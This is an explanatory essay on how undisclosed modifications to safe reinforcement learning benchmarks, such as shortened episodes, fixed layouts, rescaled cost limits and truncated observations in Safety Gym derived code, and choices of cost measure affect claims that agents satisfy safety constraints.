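# How undisclosed benchmark modifications distort claims about safe agent behavior

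## What a safety benchmark measures and what counts as an undisclosed change

A safety benchmark is a shared set of tasks for measuring how often an AI agent does something unsafe while pursuing a goal. An agent is any system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a simulated robot that learned to steer by trial and error, or a language model with access to email and a command line. Since anyone can run the same tasks, researchers can compare methods across papers. Academics and AI companies also cite benchmark scores as evidence that an agent is safe.

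In technical papers the claim usually takes the form "method A satisfies the safety constraint." Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, for instance, credit their training method with "substantially reducing constraint violations" on tasks from a benchmark called Safety-Gymnasium. A reader can't check a claim like this, or even say exactly what it asserts, without knowing seven things:

- the environment: which simulated world and task, and how long an episode (one attempt from start to finish) lasts
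- the cost: which events count as unsafe, and how heavily
- the cost limit: how much cost still counts as safe
- the training budget: how many steps of practice the agent had
- the tuning: how hard the researchers searched for good hyperparameters (settings that a researcher chooses and the agent doesn't learn, such as a learning rate), and whether they searched as hard for the baselines, the existing methods they compare against
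- the seeds: how many runs they did that differ only in the number that starts the random number generator
- the reporting rule: which runs, which moment in training and which average end up in the results

### The constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. The obvious way to make such an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it does something dangerous. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in the OpenAI paper *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, point out that a designer can't work out the right size of the penalty in advance. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They propose that the field adopt constrained reinforcement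 learning as its standard way to keep the task and the safety requirement separate.

The mathematical object behind this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world that moves in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the agent receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which counts unsafe events separately from the reward, and a number $d$, the cost limit. The agent's problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

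$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$ and $T$ is the end of the episode. In words: earn as much reward as possible, among the policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$.

Note that the constraint applies to an average. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth has an average of 25, and it passes a limit of 25. (Other safety measures look at the worst episodes instead.)

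The total cost also depends on whether it is discounted, meaning that later steps count for less. Ray and colleagues add up costs at full weight. Many other papers multiply the cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and 0.99 is a common choice for $\gamma$. If an agent is in an unsafe state on 2.5% of steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, its full-weight total is 25 and its discounted total is about 2.5. A limit of 25 is therefore roughly ten times looser when it applies to the discounted total. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines its benchmark's constraint with discounting but reports the full-weight total, and discloses the difference.

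Most algorithms in this area handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. They train the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, raise $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$, and lower it once the cost drops below. Liu and colleagues describe how, as $\lambda$ falls, the reward carries more weight again and can push the policy back across the limit, so the cost swings around $d$ during training. Whether an agent passes or fails can therefore depend on when the researchers stop training and measure its cost.

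### The standard Safety Gym setting

Ray and colleagues released a benchmark, Safety Gym, along with their proposal. In its simulated arenas, a robot has to do a job without touching or entering the wrong things. The three robots are Point, which can turn and drive on a flat plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks are Goal, where the robot travels to a series of target positions; Button, where it presses whichever button is lit; and Push, where it moves a box onto a target. The dangers include hazards (circles on the ground to stay out of), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

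Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels, for a total of 27 environments. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 have a constraint. The software generates a new layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 otherwise. What counts as unsafe is a design decision, and sometimes a slightly surprising one. In the level 1 Goal task, for example, hitting the vase in the arena adds no cost.

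Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set $d = 25$ in their experiments, so a policy at the limit does something unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. The number 25 is not part of the software. They left the limit to "the human designer of the system" and treated their own value as one more experimental setting. Even so, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, as do many of the results that people compare with each other.

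One of the ranking rules that Ray and colleagues recommend places every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. An agent that meets the limit with an average cost of 24 but barely does its task therefore beats an agent that exceeds the limit with a cost of 26 and does the task well. Any choice that moves the measured cost by a few points can reverse a ranking if the cost was already near the limit.

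Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built Safety-Gymnasium as the successor to Safety Gym after the Python interface underneath the original lost its support in 2021. They kept the three robots and three tasks, added new ones, and ran their experiments with the same limit of 25. They also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots, which oscillated too much, so the Goal task for Point uses a slightly different robot in each benchmark.

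Even "method A" can refer to more than one implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementation of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that uses the multiplier described above, with OpenAI's older code. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, the average cost was 1.5 times the limit with their version and 0.77 times with the older code. The runs used only a few seeds, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, a claim that PPO-Lagrangian satisfies the constraint on this task would have been correct only for the older code.

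The number 25 is even less informative on its own when comparing benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues also call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25, but nearly everything else about their setup differs from the 2019 experiments.

| Part of the claim | Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym | Tomilin and colleagues, CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 18 constrained environments, three robots | Eight task families at three levels, in a different simulator |
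| Cost | 1 per unsafe step | 1 per unsafe step in some tasks, an amount that grows with the violation in others |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 |
| Training budget | 10 million steps (Point, Car) or 100 million (Doggo) | 500 million steps |
| Tuning | By hand | Systematic sweeps for each method |
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Reporting rule | Average return and cost per episode, plus the cost rate over all of training | Final policy, averaged over 128 test episodes |

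### The same parts in a test of a language-model agent

Tests of language-model agents look quite different but have the same parts. The environment is a simulated workplace, such as an inbox, a file system and a browser, with a task to finish and an opportunity to do harm. The cost comes from a grader, which is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the agent's behavior counts as safe. The limit is the rate of unsafe behavior the tester considers acceptable, and often nobody writes it down. Testers usually start with a trained model, so the closest thing to a training budget is the number of steps or attempts they allow it. Tuning happens in the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that make the model an agent. Chance enters because the same model can act differently on the same task twice. The reporting rule determines whether one unsafe attempt out of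 ten counts as a failure, a tenth of a failure, or an outlier.

### Four grades of disclosure

A benchmark modification is any departure from a benchmark's published environment, scoring rule or protocol. Researchers often make them, and how much a modification misleads readers depends largely on where the researchers report it.

- **Beside the claim.** The reader meets the condition and the result together. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the episode length and the limit stand directly above the result. So does the value of a setting called α, and the discussion of the result includes an admission that, at this value, the policy frequently violates the constraint.
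- **In an appendix.** The reader can find the condition but has to go looking. Tomilin and colleagues use an appendix to explain that they made the tasks they inherited from Safety-Gymnasium harder.
- **Only in the code.** A configuration file contains the changed value, and no sentence in the paper mentions it.
- **Nowhere.** The researchers published neither a description nor the code that would reveal the change.

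A change counts as undisclosed if it appears only in code or nowhere at all. A change described in an appendix is disclosed, even if hardly anyone reads it there.

The grade applies to a particular document, though, and results pass from one document to another. One fairly well documented example is a change to Safety Gym. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zuxin Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) modified the tasks, among other things by lengthening the simulation time step and shortening the episodes. A paragraph in its appendix gives the direction of each change but no values. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) adopted the modified tasks. Its main text names the Safety Gym benchmark and cites the 2019 paper. It mentions the modifications only in one appendix sentence, which refers the reader to the 2022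 paper without listing them. The appendix of *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) contains a very similar sentence.

Nobody in this chain hid anything, but a reader who sees the 2024 results and wants to know how long an episode lasted has to go from the main text to the appendix, then to the appendix of another paper, and quite possibly then to the code. The existence of the change is still at the appendix grade, while its size may have dropped to the code grade. If a survey accurately copied the 2024 costs into a column headed "Safety Gym," it would contain no trace of the modification.

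A later paper can also supply details that earlier ones left out. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) states in its appendix that the time step is 2.5 times the original, and credits both the 2022 and the 2024 paper for this value. By this point the change has moved to Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that didn't exist when Zuxin Liu and colleagues made the change.

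### Good reasons, separate effects

The reasons for these changes are mostly good. Zuxin Liu and colleagues wanted faster training and lower computing costs. Ji and colleagues had to replace software that was no longer supported and fix two robots that shook. Tomilin and colleagues had a different research question. Their simulator is fast enough for much longer training, and they wanted tasks that would still challenge future methods.

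The reason for a change doesn't determine how it affects the claim. Suppose a researcher halves the episode to 500 steps to save time and leaves the limit at 25 unsafe steps. The permitted share of unsafe steps still doubles, from 2.5% to 5%.

Wu and colleagues defend using the modified tasks by saying that every algorithm in the comparison ran on the same ones. That seems to justify a ranking on those tasks, but it doesn't establish that the ranking would hold on the original tasks, and it doesn't support the absolute claim that a method keeps its cost under the limit on Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on their harder tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers, and they separately check one task that they could match closely across the two benchmarks. It would be nice if both the warning and the check were normal practice.

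An undisclosed change is poor evidence about anyone's motives. Page limits are tight, students inherit code from other students, and people who work on the same benchmark for years forget that outsiders don't know its conventions.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

A researcher who leaves the benchmark exactly as published still has many defensible choices that can change the result. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. A specification is one complete set of them, covering environment, method, measurement and analysis. If each of the seven parts of a safety claim had two defensible options, there would be $2^7 = 128$ specifications, and with three options each there would be 2,187. A typical paper reports one or a handful of them.

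A hypothetical example shows why this matters for safety claims. Suppose a method exceeds the cost limit, but any one specification has a 10% chance of making it look compliant. A researcher who tries ten independent specifications has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one that passes. Real specifications share code and tasks, so their results tend to be correlated and the true figure would usually be lower.

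A researcher can effectively search for a favorable result without noticing, by looking for bugs whenever the cost looks too high and stopping once it looks right. If the paper reports only the final specification, a reader can't tell whether the result took several such fixes or came on the first try.

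## Changes to the simulated environment

The environment is the first of the seven parts of a safety claim, and researchers can alter it without changing anything that looks like a safety setting. For example, the papers that used the modified Safety Gym tasks described above did not report the size of their changes, which determines whether the agents faced an easier safety test. Most of the missing numbers are in public code.

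### One modification, from paper to code

The 2022 paper *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced a training method called CVPO. Zuxin Liu and colleagues made four changes to the tasks on which they tested it. They increased the simulated time per step, shortened the episodes, and kept the objects in the same places from one episode to the next. They also built their Goal task from the Button task, so the robot drives to buttons at fixed positions instead of to goal areas that appear at random. The appendix describes all four changes, and the main text does at least present the tasks as the researchers' own designs. The README file of their code, *cvpo-safe-rl* (liuzuxin), also mentions the modified environments.

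Wu and colleagues tested their own method, CAL, on the modified tasks. They repeat the disclosure from their appendix in the README of their code, *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), and refer readers to the appendix of the 2022 paper for details.

In the CAL code, an episode lasts 400 steps, down from 1,000, and the cost limit is 10 on all five Safety Gym tasks, down from the 25 that Ray and colleagues used. The file that defines the environments still gives the maximum episode length as 1,000, but a separate training script starts a new episode after every 400 steps. Someone who checked only the environment file would miss the shorter episode length.

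Even specialists had to ask about these changes. The maintainers of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, wanted to add CVPO to it. One of them, Gaiejj, in *[Questions] Performance with default ddpg, sac, td3 and other confuse*, asked on GitHub why the layout never changes and why the episodes had gone from 1,000 steps to 500. The 2022 appendix gives a general reason for both changes, but the question links to a line of code, so the maintainers may well have discovered the fixed layout there. The 500 steps also don't match the 400 in the CAL code. Perhaps the length differed between tasks or software versions. Either way, two papers can cite the same modification and still use different episode lengths.

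### Steps, seconds and the cost limit

A cost that counts unsafe steps depends on how many steps an episode has and how much time each step covers. Two illustrative calculations show how large the effect can be. Neither describes what any of these researchers did.

Suppose the limit is $d = 25$ unsafe steps per episode, and a researcher cuts the episode from 1,000 steps to 300 without changing the limit. The permitted share of unsafe steps, $d/T$ for an episode of $T$ steps, rises from 2.5% to 8.3%. An agent that behaves the same way in both versions, and is in an unsafe state on 5% of its steps, fails the long episode with 50 unsafe steps and passes the short one with 15.

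Suppose a robot takes 0.4 seconds to drive across a hazard and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends there. The crossing has a total cost of 20 with a time step of 0.02 seconds and 8 with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Under a cost limit of 25 per episode, the robot could cross one hazard with the shorter time step and three with the longer one.

A researcher can cancel both effects by rescaling the limit, as the CAL code does. Ten unsafe steps in 400 is 2.5%, the same share as 25 in 1,000. If the time step is 2.5 times the original, as in the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, 400 steps also cover the same simulated time as 1,000 of the old ones. The table below combines these figures, and its values in seconds assume illustrative time steps of 0.02 and 0.05 seconds, which have that ratio.

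| | Original tasks | CAL code | CAL code, had the limit stayed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Length of an episode | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Cost limit | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Permitted share of unsafe steps | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.25% |
| Permitted unsafe time | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Hazard crossings of 0.4 seconds within the limit | 1 | 1 | 3 |

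The rescaling also carries over to the number that the algorithm itself works with. CVPO and CAL both learn from discounted costs, so they convert the limit for a whole episode into a discounted one:

$$d_{\gamma} = d \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the original setting gives 2.50 and the CAL setting gives 2.46. Leaving the limit at 25 in a 400-step episode would have given 6.14. The shorter episodes therefore did not loosen the safety requirement in the released CAL code.

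The raw costs can still mislead in a survey like the one imagined earlier. If it listed a method at 25 from the 2019 experiments and CAL at 10, CAL would look less than half as dangerous, although both agents would be in an unsafe state 2.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues put 10 in context by marking their limit with a dashed line on the cost plots, but someone reading only the survey wouldn't see those plots.

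A longer time step also changes the task. The agent makes 20 decisions per second instead of 50, so it has less chance to swerve at the last moment, which probably makes safe driving harder. But the agent also looks further ahead. With a discount of 0.99, events up to roughly 100 steps away substantially affect what it learns, and 100 steps cover 5 seconds instead of 2. This probably makes safe driving easier to learn. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer could well differ between methods.

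Claims about sample efficiency, meaning how little practice an agent needs, have the same problem. The example command in the CAL README trains an agent for 500 episodes of 400 steps, or 200,000 steps. The 2019 experiments used 10 million steps for the same robots, which is 50 times as many steps but only 20 times as much simulated time. This matters for safety because an agent that learns in the real world does its damage while practicing, and both the 2022 and the 2024 paper present sample efficiency as a safety advantage. The comparison within each paper is fair in this respect, since all the methods on these tasks use the same kind of step.

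### The same layout every time

Safety Gym randomizes its layouts, so each task has practically unlimited variations. This keeps agents from memorizing routes, and Ray and colleagues also wanted safe behavior to carry over to new surroundings.

In the zifanwu code, the level 1 Button task has a fixed layout. Four buttons stand at the corners of a square, five hazards form a cross between them, and four gremlins circle around fixed points. There are at most 12 trips from one button to another. The script also tests the agent in the environment it trained in, so a policy that had only learned 12 good routes could get an excellent safety score.

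The agents may not have memorized routes. They still receive sensor readings, and a policy that has learned to steer away from nearby hazards would also do well in the fixed arena. But the test can't show which of the two an agent learned. A low cost on the modified tasks is evidence that the agent avoids these hazards in these places. This is a much weaker claim than the one the original tasks support, which is that the agent avoids hazards in arrangements it has never encountered.

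Zuxin Liu and colleagues give another reason for the change besides saving time, which is that random layouts greatly increase the variance of the results. With lower variance, a researcher can detect a smaller difference between two methods with the same number of runs, so a fixed layout may show more precisely which method does better in that arena.

### Familiar names for different tasks

The objects in the arenas changed as well. In Safety Gym, the level 2 Button task has more gremlins than level 1, but in the CAL code it has 11 hazards and no gremlins. Wu and colleagues describe their Button tasks as having both static and moving obstacles, which is true of level 1 in the released code but not of level 2. The level 2 task is most likely left over from the earlier project, since it matches what the 2022 paper calls Goal, a task with buttons as goals, static obstacles and a fixed layout.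 If they are the same task, then one arena was called "Goal" in 2022 and "Button2" in 2024, and it differs from the Safety Gym tasks with those names.

This would also change how a reader ranks the tasks by difficulty. Zuxin Liu and colleagues call their Button task harder than their Goal task because the obstacles move. In the 2024 paper, level 2 of the Button task has more hazards than level 1, but the robot no longer needs to dodge moving obstacles. A reader would still expect level 2 to be harder, since levels in Safety Gym go up with the density of dangers.

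The level 1 Push task changed in the other direction. The original has one pillar and adds no cost for hitting it, while the CAL version has five and adds cost for hitting any of them. An agent that brushes against pillars would therefore have a higher cost on the modified task, even after rescaling, so this change doesn't make CAL look safer. The 2022 paper has no Push task, so readers couldn't have learned about the pillars from its appendix. Wu and colleagues mention that colliding with static obstacles adds cost, but readers need the code to learn that this differs from the original.

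The documentation in the repository is of little help because most of it was carried over unchanged from Safety Gym. The bundled copy of the original README still describes random layouts as the default, gremlins in the level 2 Button task and a single harmless pillar in the level 1 Push task. Directly above the lines that add a cost for hitting pillars, a comment still describes the pillars as unconstrained. Even a careful reader who relied on these descriptions would misunderstand the environment, and would have to read the settings to learn how it is actually configured.

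The 400 steps, the missing gremlins and the extra pillars therefore belong to the "only in the code" grade of disclosure.

### Does it help that every method faced the same tasks?

Wu and colleagues' defense of the modified tasks is a good argument as far as the comparison between methods goes. If CAL has a lower cost than CVPO in the same arena and under the same limit, a difference between arenas can't explain the result. They also tested CAL on simulated walking robots, using the cost definition and limits from earlier papers, and it did well there too.

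But identical tasks don't suit all methods equally. The CVPO settings come from work on the modified environments, and liuzuxin warns that they may need further tuning in other environments. Likewise, default settings that come from the original Safety Gym may presumably need tuning for the modified tasks. Wu and colleagues ran their baselines mostly with default settings, which may have suited the modified tasks for some baselines but not for others.

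The argument also doesn't support an absolute claim about Safety Gym. If the modified arena is easier to learn than the original, every method in the comparison could satisfy the constraint there and violate it on the original tasks.

Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that none of their five on-policy baselines (methods that learn only from the current policy's own fresh experience) satisfied the constraint on every task they tried. At least one of the five uses a Lagrange multiplier, and Ray and colleagues had found that such methods kept to the limit fairly reliably on all of Safety Gym. The 2024 results come from modified tasks and walking robots, with different implementations and tuning, so they don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, and a reader can't tell whether the methods are less reliable than people thought.

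A ranking on the modified tasks might not hold on the originals, because the changes plausibly help some methods more than others. CVPO and CAL store past experience and learn from it many times. This experience comes from the exact layout the agent will face next if the arena is fixed, but from layouts it will never face again if the arena is random. Methods that reuse old experience more could therefore gain more from the fixed layout than methods that discard it. This is speculation, but a few runs could settle it. Zuxin Liu and colleagues state that CVPO also works on the original tasks, perhaps with other settings and much longer training, but they give no results for this.

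### What the agent can see

Researchers can change the information an agent receives about the arena without changing the arena itself. By default, a Safety Gym robot detects objects with a simulated lidar, a sensor that registers how close things are in each direction. The standard tasks divide the circle around the robot into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees and give the robot one reading per sector for each kind of object, up to a distance of 3 units. At that distance, a sector is about 1.2 units wide, while a hazard in the Goal task is 0.4 units across. The readings blend slightly into neighboring sectors, which lets the robot locate an object somewhat more precisely.

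A common alternative is to give the agent the coordinates of each object. Researchers have done this for methods that plan with a learned world model, including the Robust Cross-Entropy Method and SafeDreamer. A model can learn to predict the cost quickly and accurately from coordinates, because checking whether the robot is inside a hazard takes one distance calculation. An agent with lidar has to infer this from coarse readings. An agent with coordinates can have a much lower cost simply because it has better information.

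Giving the agent object coordinates instead of lidar is a legitimate choice if the researcher wants to study planning and considers perception a separate problem. The default lidar isn't realistic either. Ray and colleagues call it "pseudo-lidar" because the software loops over a list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, and they preferred it because it behaves better for some kinds of object. But a researcher can't credit the training method with the difference between the cost of an agent that had coordinates and the published cost of an agent that had lidar.

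Changes of this kind are easy to overlook, since the arena looks the same in a picture or a video. The CAL code contains two, both in its version of the level 2 Goal task. The first extends the lidar's range from 3 units to 8, which lets the robot detect hazards across most of the arena. The second ends the episode as soon as the robot reaches its first goal, while the original sets a new goal and continues. A robot that succeeds early therefore has less time to do anything unsafe. The 2024 paper doesn't include this task, so the changes had no effect on the published results, but the task has the standard name and anyone who downloads the code can run it.

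The second change does concern tasks in the paper. For two of the walking robots, Ant and Humanoid, the code keeps only the first 27 and 45 numbers of the observation, respectively, and drops the rest, such as contact force readings. The paper's description of these tasks doesn't mention this. Other names in the code suggest that the truncation came from an earlier method called MBPO, and it may make learning easier for any method. It may have affected the comparison if the baselines, which ran from their own codebases, didn't also receive the shortened observations. The README states that all the methods shared one environment for the Safety Gym tasks, but doesn't state this for the walking robots.

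### How constrained policy optimization lost its lead

The best-known reversal in this field came from tasks that were openly presented as new. In 2017, Joshua Achiam and three co-authors introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds on TRPO, a training method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. At every update, CPO searches for the best policy that is both close to the current one and within the cost limit, and it calculates the necessary penalty on cost from scratch. A Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty gradually and can lag behind, so CPO should be better at staying within the limit throughout training. The 2017 experiments supported this.

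Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks along with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of PPO, another standard training method. To average over tasks with very different costs, they used a normalized violation:

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}$$

Here $J_c$ is the agent's average cost per episode at the end of training, $J_c^{\text{PPO}}$ is the cost of ordinary PPO, which ignores safety, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means the agent kept to the limit, and a value of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The return (the total reward per episode) is normalized similarly, with PPO at 1.

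| Method | Return, all 18 tasks | Violation, all 18 tasks | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

CPO's overall violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method. On the level 1 Button task with the Point robot, where ordinary PPO has a cost of about 148 and the limit is 25, a violation of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 98, and a violation of 0.026 to a cost of about 28. Ray and colleagues state that their result contradicts the one from 2017. Achiam was a lead author of both papers, so the 2019 result is hard to attribute to bias against CPO.

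The four-legged Doggo robot exaggerates the contrast between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. CPO did worse there than an agent that ignores safety, while the Lagrangian methods kept their costs down but earned almost no reward (a normalized return of 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian). Low costs are weak evidence of safe learning when the robot hardly gets anywhere. Without Doggo, CPO's average violation falls to about 0.36, still more than ten times as high as for the Lagrangian methods, which earned a fair amount of reward with the two simpler robots.

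Three seeds are few for judging any single task, but the 18 tasks give 54 runs per method, and CPO did clearly worse with all three robots. Chance seems unlikely to explain the overall result.

The other confounds are more serious. Ray and colleagues infer that their tasks are harder than those researchers had previously used to test CPO, and they suspect that CPO's approximations at each update aren't accurate enough for them. They also left out a component of the 2017 setup, a learned predictor of failures that added to the cost signal before the unsafe event itself. They tuned every method by hand and warn that the results don't show each method's best performance. Because the 2019 experiments changed the tasks, the method and the tuning together, we can't tell from them alone which change was responsible.

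In the 2022 CVPO experiments, Zuxin Liu and colleagues included CPO among their baselines and report that it failed to satisfy the constraint on their Goal and Button tasks. They mention no such failure on their third kind of task, Circle, in which the robot earns reward for driving in a circle and has to stay between two boundaries. The 2017 experiments included tasks of this type. If CPO did keep to the limit on Circle, then the same team found it adequate on the old kind of task and inadequate on the newer kinds, which would suggest that the tasks are a large part of the explanation. This is only one paper, though, and the settings may have suited Circle better for other reasons.

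The same experiments also provide evidence on whether rankings transfer. Both Lagrangian baselines satisfied the constraint better than CPO, as in 2019, even though the arenas now had fixed layouts and longer time steps. So at least one large difference between methods seems to have persisted after the modification. Smaller differences, like those between a new method and its closest competitor, may be less likely to persist.

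The claim that CPO satisfies constraints was therefore fair for some tasks but not for others. Readers could tell which fairly easily, because the 2019 tasks had a new name. If the same tasks had been released as an update under the old names, the result would have looked like a failed replication, and people might have spent a long time searching for a bug.

### Better names and paired results

Giving the modified tasks their own names would remove most of the confusion around them. Safety Gym tasks have names such as Safexp-PointButton1-v0, where v0 is the version number. The CAL code still uses v0 for the modified tasks. A single line in one file sets the version for every task, so the fix would take seconds. Readers who saw "PointButton1-v1" in a results table would then know to look up what v1 means.

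Keeping the old names can cause problems beyond the paper. The modified package is also called safety_gym, so if someone installs it in place of the original, any other script that loads Safexp-PointButton1-v0 will run on the modified task without a warning. The package also includes the original scoring function, which uses a limit of 25 and compares costs with those of PPO on the original tasks. If an agent had a cost of 20 on a modified task, twice the rescaled limit, the function would return a violation of zero. The CAL training script does not call this function, but other users of the package might.

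Software can catch some of these changes. Safety Gym has a test that compares the observations in each task with a stored reference to detect accidental changes. A similar test could cover the episode length, the time step, the layout rule and the number of each kind of object, and could block a changed task from running under an old name. For readers who never open the code, a short table in the paper with the old and new value of each setting would be enough. Reporting the cost as a percentage of steps alongside the total would also help, since 2.5% means much the same in a 400-step episode as in a 1,000-step one.

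Only new experiments can show whether a result carries over to the original tasks. Running everything twice would defeat the purpose of a modification meant to save computing time, but a small subset could be enough for a check. Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks for teams with small budgets, covering every robot, every kind of task and both constrained levels. Researchers could develop a method on the faster modified tasks, then report results for the final version and the two strongest baselines on those six, or even on one or two of them, with the original layouts, time step and limit. If the ranking held, there would be some reason to trust the modified tasks as a faster substitute. If it changed, readers would want to know that before relying on either set of results.

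## Cost limits and safety measures

A researcher can make an unsafe result count as safe without changing the published environment or the agent's behavior, by raising the cost limit or measuring cost differently. For example, *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compared eleven training methods on the level 2 Goal task with the Point robot, with a target cost of zero. None of the eleven met that target, but seven had average costs between 8.7 and 18 per episode and would pass the usual limit of 25.

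### What an average leaves out

Suppose a researcher tests an agent for 100 episodes with a limit of $d = 25$. The cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10. The mean is 20, so the agent satisfies the constraint, even though one episode in ten has a cost eight times the limit. A second agent with a cost of 30 in every episode fails the constraint.

The table compares the two agents on six measures, where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $N$ is the number of episodes.

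| Measure | Formula | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 20 | 30 |
| Share of episodes with any cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0]$ | 10% | 100% |
| Share of episodes over the limit | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | 10% | 100% |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes | $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | 200 | 30 |
| Mean excess cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0, C_i - d)$ | 17.5 | 5 |
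| Mean excess among episodes over the limit | excess cost ÷ share over the limit | 175 | 5 |

The erratic agent looks safer on the first three measures and more dangerous on the last three. If the limit were 35, the steady agent would never exceed it and would look safer on the third measure too.

The right measure depends on the harm. If each unsafe step wears down a part slightly, the total matters, and the mean is a sensible summary. If 200 unsafe steps in a row would wreck the robot, the worst episodes matter more. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the fourth measure, conditional value at risk, and calls a policy tail-safe only if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is no more than the limit. The erratic agent would fail this test by a wide margin.

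A small test can miss the bad episodes. A researcher who ran the erratic agent for only 10 episodes would have a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of seeing no cost. Reporting a standard deviation helps a little. The erratic agent's result would be 20 ± 60, which should make a reader suspicious, but many distributions have that mean and standard deviation.

These disagreements occur in practice. Wagner and colleagues report the "safety probability," the share of episodes with no cost, alongside the mean cost. On a task in which a simulated swimmer has to stay below a speed limit, a baseline called CUP had a mean cost of 0.14 and a safety probability of 0.90. Their own method, SB-TRPO, had a higher mean cost, 0.87, but also a higher safety probability, 0.98. CUP therefore looks safer by mean cost and SB-TRPO by safety probability, although the costs varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence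 about which method is safer.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. A-Lag went over its cost budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. Yet the mean excess cost across all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because A-Lag went over by about 12 on average when it exceeded the budget, compared with 6 for Safe AD. A-Lag would look about twice as safe in a paper that reported only how often each method went over budget, but no safer than Safe AD in one that reported only the mean excess cost.

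### When a cost limit bounds the chance of harm

An agent can satisfy a safety constraint with a limit of 25 and still be likely to do something unsafe, though readers may take "satisfies the safety constraint" to mean that it probably won't. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is careful about this distinction. It includes a theorem that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects satisfies the constraint. That probability refers to chance events during learning and doesn't bound the cost of any single episode.

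If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit below 1 on expected cost also limits the probability of unsafe behavior. Every episode with an unsafe step has a total cost of at least 1, so an agent with an expected cost of at most 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of doing anything unsafe in an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this link to keep the chance of harm below $\delta$ in an episode with $T+1$ states. It assigns a cost of $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each safe one, and requires an expected total of at most 0. The $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ terms add up to $-\delta$ over the episode, so the expected number of unsafe states must be at most $\delta$.

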